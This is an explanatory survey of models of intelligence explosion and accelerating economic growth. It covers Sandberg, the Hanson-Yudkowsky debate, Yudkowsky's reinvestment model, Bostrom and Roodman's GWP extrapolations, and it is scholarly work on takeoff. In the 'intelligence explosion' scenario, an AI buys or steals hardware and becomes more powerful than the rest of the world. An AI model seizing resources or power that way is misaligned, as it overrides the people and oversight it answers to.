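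The acceleration in those trends is mild. Kurzweil fitted a formula to the computing power that $1,000 bought during the twentieth century. The growth rate in his formula rises by only about 1.2% a year, so it takes 57 years to double. Under the formula, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023, or 2025 if growth stayed at its 2005 rate. Acceleration matters more for the later forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of all human brains around 2049. Without it, the date would be about 2063.

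### Singularities in economics and in cities

In a 2007 paper that Sandberg discusses, Hakenes and Irmen ruled out singularities in advance. They required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never start from zero at a finite date in the past. Under the power law, an exponent above 1 violates the first condition and an exponent below 1 violates the second, so only an exponent of exactly 1, which gives exponential growth, satisfies both. Sandberg saw no reason why such an abstract model should have to hold for all time. He compared its infinities to those in the equations of gravity, which mark the limits of that theory.

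Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) give an example from outside AI in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*. In their data, doubling a city's population goes with about 2.4 times as many patents in America, but only about 1.8 times as much road surface in Germany. If the resources for growth increase faster than population, as patents do, the equation for a city's size has a finite-time singularity. Bettencourt and colleagues expect resources to run out first, causing the city to collapse unless a major innovation restarts growth. Each such innovation has to come sooner than the last.

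The equation assumes that a city changes as it grows in the same way that large cities differ from small ones. *Scaling trajectories of cities*, a study of Sweden, casts doubt on this because wages rose more with population as a city grew than a comparison between cities would suggest. The Swedish results still show increasing returns, but the exponent measured across cities may be the wrong one for forecasting.

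### Fitting curves to turning points in history

Sandberg's survey also covers attempts to measure acceleration directly, by listing major turning points in history and measuring the gaps between them. Gerald Hawkins fitted a formula to five "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thought, and the predicted dates converge on 2053. The physicist Theodore Modis collected turning points from many sources and fitted an S-shaped curve that put the present near the middle, which implies that change will slow. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade.

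Sandberg gives several reasons to distrust such fits. There are few data points, and much more is known about recent times. Recent events also seem more dramatic to the people who draw up the lists. Authors can unknowingly pick events that suit their expectations, and those who already believe in a singularity are more likely to try fitting one. In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (2011), a shorter version of the survey, Sandberg calls the usefulness of these and other attempts to fit real data "debatable".

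In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber observes that the intervals between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years seem to shrink towards zero within a few decades, and asks whether this is a by-product of how people remember the past. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), he puts the convergence around 2040 and suggests that people and history books may give equal space to time intervals that get exponentially longer further back. Someone who remembers one great event from the last century, one from the two centuries before that and one from the four before those will always find history converging on their own time, even if they live in the year 1500.

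Modis's later work has the same problem, despite his efforts to reduce it. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) combines 128 events into 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to the emergence of AI in 2023. The method treats all 14 as equally important and defines the complexity that each one adds as inversely proportional to the time until the next. A milestone followed by a 100-year gap adds ten times as much complexity as one followed by a 1,000-year gap, so any list that is crowded near the present will show complexity rising steeply. Modis acknowledges the subjectivity and tried to offset it by writing to more than 100 Nobel laureates and adding a list from ChatGPT. Using more lists helps reduce the effect of personal quirks, but not of a bias towards the recent past that all the contributors share.

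The fitted curve matches the data closely, but this does not test the assumption used to produce the data. The forecasts have been less accurate. Modis's earlier work expected the next milestone around 2033, ten years later than the date now given to AI. The new curve puts the milestone after AI at 2050 to 2052.

Population figures leave less room for choice, though Sandberg notes that they track technology only indirectly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a hyperbolic curve for world population that became infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. World population has not followed such curves since about 1970.

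### Sandberg's conclusions

Sandberg thought the most solid finding was that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth, as they did in models of economies, information and city size. The number of models that agree is weak evidence, however, because, as Sandberg points out, almost any equation in which a quantity feeds its own growth gives at least exponential growth, and a slight economy of scale makes it faster. It was still unclear whether a model closely tied to reality would behave the same way. The finding also doesn't give a date for the singularity, which can be arbitrarily far off if the increasing returns are slight.

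Sandberg's second conclusion was that extremely rapid growth should follow if people could cheaply copy minds, whether as AI systems or as simulated human brains. Both Hanson's models and models with endogenous technology support this. Hanson's result is the stronger evidence because it doesn't require increasing returns or research by machines. Progress towards AI or brain emulation would therefore provide evidence about future growth that lists of historical turning points do not.

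Sandberg valued the models mainly because writing equations forces people to state their assumptions. He thought that seeing how a changed assumption alters the outcome may be more useful than the predictions. For example, Kurzweil's model assumes that the resources for computing grow independently of knowledge. This is easy to miss in prose, but anyone can find the term in the equations and change it.

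Sandberg also found a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Solomonoff's machines become cheaper and more numerous, and Moravec's become faster, but neither model describes how a mind designs a more intelligent one. Sandberg thought this might be the most important problem in the field and the hardest, because solving it seems to require a general understanding of superhuman minds, or at least a way to bound their abilities and how fast they could grow.

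## Yudkowsky's 2013 agenda: returns on cognitive reinvestment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, tried to get other researchers to fill the gap that Sandberg had found. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked for models of what happens when minds put effort into building better minds. The 93-page paper, which MIRI (2013) released that April, presents evidence and arguments about how to interpret it, but no such model. Many of the arguments come from an earlier debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky invites people with a background in mathematical economics to turn them into curves.

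### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in a long series of posts on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden explosion. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have almost unprecedented effects, but they disagreed about whether a single hand-written AI system could suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book, Hanson put the chance of this below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

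Hanson argued from the history of innovation, in which most of the value has come from many small improvements that many people make and others soon copy. As a contrasting case, Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that develops tools that improve each other, keeps the improvements to itself, and eventually dominates most industries. The nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build such a set of tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and asked why self-improving AI would be different.

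Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools improved only a small part of the work. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better improves the team by 2.5%, which may be too little to lead to the next improvement. If it accounts for half of the performance, making it 50% better improves the team by 25%. Copying and pasting saves some typing but doesn't change the brain that thinks up the sentences, whereas an AI system could rewrite the part that does the thinking.

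Yudkowsky saw the same difference in the history of life. Natural selection produced ever more complex animals, and human brains produced ever better technology, but the results rarely changed the process that produced them (the evolution of sex was one exception). A self-improving AI system's results would change the process, so past growth rates, which come from processes that stayed nearly constant, would be a poor guide to how fast it would improve.

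Hanson checked this idea against the historical record. If changes to the process matter most, the arrival of humans should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, yet the three jumps were of similar size. Yudkowsky replied that growth is a bad measure of better design. For example, wolves that hunt 20% better but burn 10% more energy can end up fewer in number, because they live off the same prey. This may be true, but it leaves the theory without a historical measurement that could count against it. Hanson saw little reason to believe a theory that Yudkowsky couldn't connect to the record.

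They also disagreed about who would gain. Hanson thought that each transition had spread its gains more evenly than the last, mainly because information leaks. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that growth would stay spread across the economy if AI systems were similar enough to trade code and inventors earned more by selling improvements than by hoarding them. One system would pull ahead if designs were too different to share improvements, projects kept their work secret, and capability rose so steeply near the end that a seven-day lead was decisive. Yudkowsky leaned towards the second outcome, mainly because he expected high returns, but he conceded that chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to share their code.

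### Minds as a chain reaction

The paper's central question is how much further improvement each improvement produces. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. (This k is unrelated to the one in the growth equations above.) The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

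The speed of the reaction depends on the length of each round as well as on k. With a k of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. Most neutrons are "prompt", meaning they appear immediately, but about 0.6% come out later, when the products of the split atoms decay. The prompt neutrons alone gave a k of 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late ones arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

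An AI system that has to wait for new chip factories resembles the slow reactor, and one that rewrites its own code resembles the fast one. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that gains 0.1% an hour. With constant reinvestment, the second grows about 6,300-fold in a year. This is one reason why Yudkowsky expected takeoff to depend mostly on software. (Davidson's later models give hardware a much larger role.)

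Yudkowsky describes three scenarios:

- **Intelligence fizzle (k below 1).** An effort of w improves the system by only log(w). Reinvesting the gain gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. If w is 1,000, the first step gives 6.908, and endless reinvestment raises this only to 6.915.
- **Intelligence combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI systems join an economy of billions of people. No single system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
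- **Intelligence explosion (prompt k well above 1).** One system improves its own software and buys or steals more hardware. It then solves a problem such as predicting the structure of proteins, uses custom proteins to build molecular machines, and uses those to build much faster computers.

In the third scenario, takeoff starts when a system's self-improvement no longer levels off and ends when the system is more powerful than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky left open whether reaching superintelligence would take years or seconds.

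One step in this scenario now looks weaker. Yudkowsky argued that if protein structure prediction could be solved by thinking alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction in 2020, and the nanotechnology did not follow. AlphaFold is not the superintelligent system his argument assumed, but predicting structures was clearly not the main obstacle.

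If k and the length of each round stay constant, growth is exponential, however large k is. Growth becomes superexponential only if k rises or the rounds get shorter. The chain reaction therefore distinguishes growth from decline, but not exponential growth from a finite-time singularity.

### Evidence from evolution, chips, chess and science

Yudkowsky doesn't expect a single law of returns. Some investments in thinking have produced exponential returns and others logarithmic ones, and a good model should explain all of these cases.

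Yudkowsky argues mostly from human evolution. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each gain in intelligence had needed ten times as much natural selection as the one before, the second step should have taken much longer than the first. Brain size is further evidence. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, brains would have shrunk to save energy as they became more efficient.

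The dates are weak evidence by themselves, because they depend on which fossils have names. Selection for intelligence also probably grew stronger over time, as Yudkowsky admits, so the short second step may have used much more selection than its length suggests. Yudkowsky replies that natural selection can't work with tiny gains. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and needs about 875 generations to spread through 500,000 individuals. Mutations with much smaller benefits would hardly ever spread. But this argument sets a minimum for gains in fitness, and gains in intelligence could be smaller. Yudkowsky grants that a slight advantage in intelligence could greatly raise fitness, for example through competition for mates.

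Hanson attributes human success to culture. Once people could pass on what they had learned, they accumulated knowledge in a way chimpanzees could not. A species gains that ability only once, so human history may be weak evidence about the benefits of better brains. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed this threshold, since they still can't copy skills directly from one brain to another.

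Yudkowsky uses Moore's law to ask what would happen if researchers sped up along with their computers. If people working at a constant speed make computers twice as fast every 18 months, researchers running on those computers would finish each doubling in half the time of the last, and computer speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't trust this figure, which comes from the same reasoning as Moravec's model. But he argues that if the difficulty of improving chips rose fast enough to cancel the speed-up, human engineers could not have sustained exponential progress.

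Human engineers, however, sustained Moore's law with exponentially growing research spending, though Yudkowsky points out that computing power grew faster than the spending. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an essay on AI projects, suggests that growing effort explains the acceleration. It cites a study of industries with exponentially falling costs, where production doubles faster than costs halve. Doubling production therefore less than doubles what a dollar buys, which is below the threshold for acceleration. Jones's estimate for chips, which counts research labor instead of production, implies an r of about 5, far above the threshold. Whether Moore's law supports an explosion therefore depends on whether the modeler counts production or research labor as the input.

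Chess programs provide evidence for both sides. When a program gets exponentially more computing power, its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rises only linearly, which looks like a fizzle. But better software has raised ratings even with less computing power. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. Deep Rybka 3, a later program, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of that computing power. Human programmers made these improvements, so they don't show that a program could improve itself.

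How good the returns look also depends on the unit. In the Elo system, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in odds, and returns that look logarithmic in Elo points look much better in odds. Nobody knows which unit, if either, corresponds to the ability to improve AI.

Science is probably the best evidence for a fizzle. The number of scientists has grown enormously, but Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He attributes this to the way people work together, rather than to discoveries getting harder, which is the usual explanation. He argues that people communicate slowly, need many years of training, and depend on inefficient institutions. His example is a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 internet players.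 In an update to the paper, he concedes that Kasparov was reading the team's discussions, which makes the game much weaker evidence.

In the ideas production function, harder discoveries mean a high β and poor teamwork means a low λ. Long-run growth depends on their ratio, r = λ/β, so the two are hard to tell apart from growth data. For example, r is 0.33 both when λ = 1 and β = 3 and when λ = 0.2 and β = 0.6. If AI researchers worked together perfectly, λ would be 1, and r would stay at 0.33 in the first case but rise to 1.67 in the second, enough for an explosion. Yudkowsky's explanation would make a large difference if it were true, but he offers it as a guess from outside the field.

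### From arguments to curves

Hanson preferred to extrapolate measured trends. Yudkowsky objected by citing the economist Robert Lucas, who pointed out in 1976 that the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment had shifted once the Federal Reserve tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. A trend can break down when the behavior behind it changes. All technology trends so far come from human brains of nearly constant design, so Yudkowsky wanted to model what produces the trends.

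Yudkowsky proposed to build models of returns on cognitive reinvestment in three steps. Researchers would first write each position in the debate as a set of curves that relate cumulative investment to results, and state which historical facts rule out which curves. They would then put the positions into a common format, so that readers could see which assumptions lead to which outcomes. In the last and most ambitious step, they would assign probabilities to a wide range of curves, update them on the historical record, and work out what the curves that remain plausible predict for AI.

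A simple example shows how this could work. Let P be all the effort that has gone into improving a mind, and suppose that its intelligence I rises as a power of P:

I = P^a

If outsiders supply the effort at a steady rate, as natural selection roughly did, the growth of I reveals a. Now suppose that the mind supplies the effort itself, at a rate equal to I. Yudkowsky calls this step folding the curve in on itself. It gives

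dI/dt = a·I^(2 − 1/a)

This is the rule dA/dt = k·A^m again, with m = 2 − 1/a. If a is 0.5, m is 0 and intelligence grows linearly. If a is 1, it grows exponentially. If a is 1.5, m is about 1.33 and intelligence reaches a finite-time singularity, meaning it becomes infinite at a finite date. When research has no duplication (λ = 1), a equals r, the returns to software research, which later modelers estimated from data.

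Yudkowsky thinks that intelligence rose linearly with natural selection, or somewhat faster. This puts a at 1 or slightly above, on the border between exponential growth and a singularity, and the fossil record is too coarse to determine which side it is on. Exponential growth could also be very fast, since computers work much faster than evolution, but that speed can't be estimated from fossils either.

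Yudkowsky didn't carry out such a calculation. The paper has few equations and gives no estimate of k for AI, no growth rate and no date. On timing, he writes, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" He hoped formal models would settle a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether a system less intelligent than people could start an explosion, and whether progress would already be slowing down when AI reached the human level. He expected the models to confirm that an explosion would happen. He admitted that if a trustworthy model predicted otherwise, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it.

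### Hanson's reply

Hanson read a draft and answered its criticism that his models count only additional minds and ignore faster or better ones. He wrote that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean treating it as negligible, since almost every model has to leave out something important. Yudkowsky printed the reply in a footnote and agreed, but added that these omissions all make the estimate too low.

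Hanson had stated his position more fully in a blog post two months before the paper came out. The post is included in his book with Yudkowsky. He granted that the ability to redesign minds would be a new factor and could help AI systems improve themselves. But he argued that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, while growth has jumped only three times, so one more factor is unlikely to cause a jump unless there is a specific reason to expect it. He thought such reasons should come from the economics of growth, where many researchers had tested their concepts on real cases, rather than from concepts invented for this one question.

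Yudkowsky objected, as he had in 2008, that all those real cases involved human minds. Both he and Hanson had very little data. Hanson was generalizing from three jumps in growth, and Yudkowsky largely from the evolution of one species.

### Grace, Bostrom and the economists

MIRI commissioned Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which compares the gains from better algorithms with the gains from better hardware in areas such as chess and factoring large numbers. The gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, and they mostly came in small steps. Their size supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on software, while the small steps fit Hanson's view of innovation. But to calculate a return on investment, a modeler would also need to know how much research went into the algorithms.

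The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question into a formula in the book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system supplies all the optimization power itself, in proportion to its intelligence I, the formula becomes dI/dt = I/R, where R is recalcitrance. If R is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows linearly. If R falls as a power of I, there is a finite-time singularity, meaning that I becomes infinite in a finite time.

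The formula separates effort from the difficulty of the task, or recalcitrance, but recalcitrance has no natural unit and is usually estimated from the progress it is supposed to explain. It is also uncertain whether recalcitrance is rising or falling. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* notes that falling computing costs could suggest falling recalcitrance, but they partly reflect progress in other industries. In many other systems, improvements get harder as effort accumulates.

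When the debate book came out, a post on the economics website Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralized way. But the writer was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. One reason was that people learn more about the world by observing it than by imagining it, which would limit what a mind could gain by thinking harder.

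Yudkowsky had considered a similar objection. Faster thinking would not much help particle physicists, who have to wait for accelerators, or astronomers, who have to wait for telescopes. But he noted that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers, not equipment, are the bottleneck in most fields. In 2017 the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones analyzed such bottlenecks in a growth model.

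## David Roodman's stochastic model of world economic history, 2020

Hanson had extrapolated from economic history, and Yudkowsky had objected that trends produced by human minds might not last. In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), asked what the historical record implies by itself. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fits one equation, which does not include AI, to 12,000 years of gross world product (GWP) and calculates when GWP would become infinite, with a margin of error.

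Roodman calls this an "outside view", a forecast from past patterns that ignores the details of the present case. He wanted to compare it with the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, as population growth slows and poor countries finish catching up.

### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

Roodman's equation is a descendant of one for population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. In many species crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that people, who can communicate, instead form ever larger coalitions against nature, so that a bigger population grows faster. Their best fit was

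N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. Population is almost inversely proportional to the time left, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The curve typically misses the estimates by about 7%.

The formula reaches infinity on November 13, 2026, von Foerster's birthday, and the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek". But the statistics were real, and the paper gives the date a margin of error of 5.5 years. It also calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

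The predicted date has now passed. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, but the total population took decades to fall below the curve. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts it above the curve as late as 1994. For 2019 the formula gives 23 billion people, three times the actual number. The margin of 5.5 years covered only how precisely the data determined the curve, not the chance that the relationship between population and growth would change, as it did when birth rates fell.

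### Kremer's model of people and ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the acceleration an economic explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The simplest version takes three lines:

Y = A·P^α

Y/P = c, so A = c·P^(1−α)

(dA/dt)/A = g·P, so (dP/dt)/P = g·P/(1−α)

In the first line, output Y depends on technology A and population P, and the exponent α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. The second line is the Malthusian assumption that population grows until income per person falls back to a subsistence level c. In the third, everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Population has to keep pace with technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to its size. This is the rule dA/dt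 = k·A^m with m = 2 and population in place of A, and it has a finite-time singularity.

Kremer tested this theory on population estimates going back a million years. According to Roodman, the growth rate in Kremer's regressions rose in proportion to population raised to the power 1.03 in one version and 1.22 in another, close to the power of 1 that the theory predicts.

The third line ignores the possibility that ideas get harder to find. With Jones's ideas production function in its place, the growth rate of population is proportional to P^B, where

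B = λ − β·(1 − α)

If λ is 1 and α is two thirds, B falls from 1 to two thirds as β rises from 0 to 1. Growth still accelerates when β is 1, because the growing population supplies more and more researchers. It stops accelerating only when β reaches 3.

### Growth with random shocks

Roodman applied the same idea to GWP, which he considered a better measure of the capacity to innovate than population. Without randomness, his equation for the growth rate of GWP is

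(dY/dt)/Y = s·Y^B + δ

Here, s reflects how much output people reinvest and how productive that investment is. B measures how strongly the economy's size affects its growth rate. The last term, δ, is negative and represents depreciation, such as lost knowledge and worn-out equipment. (It is unrelated to the δ in the ideas production function.) Growth is exponential if B is 0, but any B above 0 leads to a finite-time singularity once the economy is big enough to outgrow depreciation.

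The full model is a stochastic differential equation, which gives Y a small random push at every instant:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first part is the equation above. In the second part, dW is a random number with an average of zero, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Each shock changes Y, and Y determines later growth, so the effects accumulate. An epidemic that shrinks the economy can delay the next invention by centuries, while a lucky early invention leads to others. Each run of the equation is an alternative history. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), an essay for general readers, graphs twenty such histories starting in 10,000 BCE. One explodes before 3000 BCE, and some have still not exploded by 5000 CE.

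The randomness also solves a problem with unevenly spaced data. The first two figures in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine. Kremer's regression treats the growth between any two dates as a single step with a random error added at the end. Roodman points out that this is inconsistent, because a shock in the first five years alters growth in the next five, so running a five-year model twice doesn't give the ten-year version of the same model. A stochastic equation avoids this by giving a probability distribution for GWP after a gap of any length. When Roodman tried both methods on simulated histories with a known B, the regression's estimates were nearly three times as widely scattered as the stochastic model's.

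Roodman chose the square-root form of the shocks because it makes the equation solvable, and he admits that it may make history look more or less random than it was. It seems to make the modern economy too random. With the fitted values, the shocks in 2019 have a standard deviation of about 10% of GWP a year, while yearly growth in his own data stayed between about −1% and 7% from 1950 to 2019.

### The data and the 2047 result

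Gross world product (GWP) is population multiplied by income per person. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplied 4 million people by $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of a bare subsistence income, and got $1.6 billion in 1990 prices. For 2019, he used a population of 7.6 billion and a GWP of $73.6 trillion. The population figures before 1500 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Maddison estimated incomes for only a few early dates, and Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose along with population. He gave the oldest figures a third as much weight as the newest.

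The fit gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and clearly rejects exponential growth. Projected from its 2019 level, GWP becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that it never becomes infinite is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

That probability is so small because the fitted growth rate is positive whenever GWP exceeds about $70 million. Random shocks would have to shrink the world economy roughly a millionfold to prevent the explosion. The figure depends on the equation having the right form and continuing to hold, so it provides almost no information about the actual chance that growth will explode.

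The date is easy to approximate by hand. With a B of 0.55, doubling GWP multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. GWP doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, so the next doubling should take 13 years and the one after that 8.9 years. All the doublings after 2019 add up to 41 years, which puts the infinity in 2060. Roodman's date is earlier because the fitted curve has GWP growing at about 7% a year at its 2019 level, while the actual rate since 2000 was 3.7%.

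The result also depends on which data go into the fit:

| Data | B | Median year of infinite GWP |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

Roodman "mildly" prefers the first row because the earliest figures are the most speculative and because ideas could not spread before language as they do now. He also suspects that yearly data mix in short-term swings around a trend, which would make B look too small. This is a reasonable argument, but switching to yearly data moves the date by 26 years, more than the stated margin of error.

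Roodman posted the paper to arXiv in May 2026, still dated June 15, 2020 and with data ending in 2019. Growth since 2019 has not moved towards the curve. If GWP were on course to become infinite in 2047 with a B of 0.55, it would be growing by about 9% in 2026, nearly three times the 3.1% the IMF expected.

### Roodman's tests of the model

Roodman also tested how well the model would have predicted history. He fitted it to the data up to one date, simulated many paths to the next date, and compared them with actual GWP. GWP in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths simulated from 1700. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four values since 1990 were low relative to the simulations.

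The equation assumes that shocks are independent, but high and low results come in runs, and a formal test rejects independence. Nicholas Joseph, who summarized the work for the Alignment Newsletter, likewise objected that a good model should not keep missing in the same direction, even if it misses in one period. He added that an exponential fits the last 70 years quite well, and he was unsure whether that trend or the longer one was the right guide to the future.

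The recent misses change the forecast considerably. When Roodman ended the same series in 2000, the median date for the infinity was 2031. Adding the data up to 2019 moved it to 2047, 16 years later for 19 more years of data. A date that recedes almost as fast as time passes is a poor basis for planning, although the estimate could stabilize if growth picked up.

The equation does worse on other measures. Fitted to population alone, it gives a median explosion date of 2175. When it is fitted to income per person, the typical explosion comes before 6600 BCE, because the equation can't produce thousands of years of flat incomes followed by a sudden rise. Roodman expected trouble with income, since the Malthusian explanation for flat incomes needs at least two quantities, population and technology, and his model has only one.

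### Several inputs instead of one

A curve may fit past growth without reflecting its causes. Roodman addresses this concern by deriving similar behavior from a standard growth model whose inputs are technology, capital, population, education and natural resources.

Roodman's essay gives the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labor, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment doubles every input. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36, after only quadrupling in the first generation, so growth is speeding up.

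The standard model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, avoids this outcome by making technology and labor exogenous, with constant growth rates that hold the rest of the economy to a steady pace. Roodman argues that such models produce steady growth only because the modeler assumes it. If every input depends on output, the economy almost always explodes or decays, and a tiny difference in starting values can determine which. In one simulation, an economy whose technology, capital and education all start at 0.03117 explodes around 1800, while one where they start at 0.03107 declines forever.

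Ideas would have to become much harder to find to prevent the explosion. In Roodman's example β would have to reach 10, and he estimates it at about 4 from US data, counting research spending as the input. A β of 3 was enough to stop growth from accelerating in the version of Kremer's model above, because land accounts for a third of production in that version, while natural resources account for only a tenth in Roodman's. A tenth may suit an industrial economy, but it is probably too low for the farming societies that supply most of his data points.

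Roodman then lets natural resources change. They renew slowly, and economic activity uses them up. At first the slow renewal helps, and the explosion comes about a thousand years earlier. But the exploding economy exhausts the resources, and output falls to zero. Roodman picked the numbers for illustration, and nobody in the simulation conserves a resource when it becomes scarce, so the example isn't evidence that collapse is likely. It shows that a model can reproduce accelerating growth without output going to infinity.

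### What the infinity could mean

Like other modelers, Roodman does not expect infinite output. He suggests that the equation omits three things that would become important at high growth rates. New technology takes time to spread, but in the equation it spreads instantly. People would change how much they save and invest if the economy began to transform. Production also needs energy, and the supply from the sun and the earth's interior is limited.

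The delays would prevent infinite output but still allow enormous growth, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of such growth. The energy limit could lead to a plateau or a crash. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could spike, plunge or do both.

This conclusion is more cautious than predicting a date for the singularity, but both depend on growth speeding up as output rises. If that feedback stops, the instability and the singularity both disappear.

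### The dispute over ancient data

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, had been examining the historical evidence at the same time. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he argues that the evidence barely supports a long trend of accelerating growth. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman uses the same atlas as Kremer for this period.

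Even taking the figures as accurate, Garfinkel found little acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. When he fitted a power law to population data up to 1700, the exponent could have been anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes exponential growth. Giving longer intervals more weight produced clearer acceleration, but mostly because of the single figure for growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Adding the last three centuries doesn't settle the question, because a world with no growth until 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also produce a positive exponent, even though its growth rate rose only once.

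Garfinkel leans towards such a jump, or a few of them, as in Hanson's exponential modes. Most economic historians he had read describe the Industrial Revolution as a break with the past. It began in Britain, although China had about 30 times as many people, which is hard to explain if population drives invention. Farming societies also got nearly all their energy from plants, and fossil fuels removed that limit. Garfinkel also notes that Kremer's model may stop predicting acceleration if one of its key parameters is estimated from recent data. Jones's β of about 3 for the US economy would have this effect in the formula above.

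The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that bad data should make people less certain of both theories. He argued that a steady tendency to accelerate is the simpler theory, since a series of separate exponentials needs more parameters and fits the better data since 1500 badly. He also showed that the evidence for acceleration depends heavily on the figure for the year 1. In Roodman's series, GWP grows about fivefold from then until 1700. At that pace it would have grown 13,000-fold in the previous 10,000 years, but the series shows only a 49-fold increase, so growth must have sped up. If the figure for the year 1 is too low and output only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase, and most of the evidence for acceleration disappears. Christiano accepted that an error of this size was plausible.

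Roodman had tested how errors in the data would affect his results. Cutting the oldest GWP figures by about 63%, and later ones by progressively less, moved the median date only to 2050. Raising them in the same way moved it to 2043. The date is therefore not very sensitive to ancient GWP. But these tests shift all the old figures in the same direction, while Garfinkel worries that individual figures may be wrong in ways that create or hide a trend. The tests also can't distinguish smooth acceleration from a jump.

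In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman conceded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that the episodes may be over. He objected that much of Garfinkel's essay tests whether the growth rate rises in proportion to population, that is, whether B equals 1. Any B above 0 is enough for a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above 0 was the more important question.

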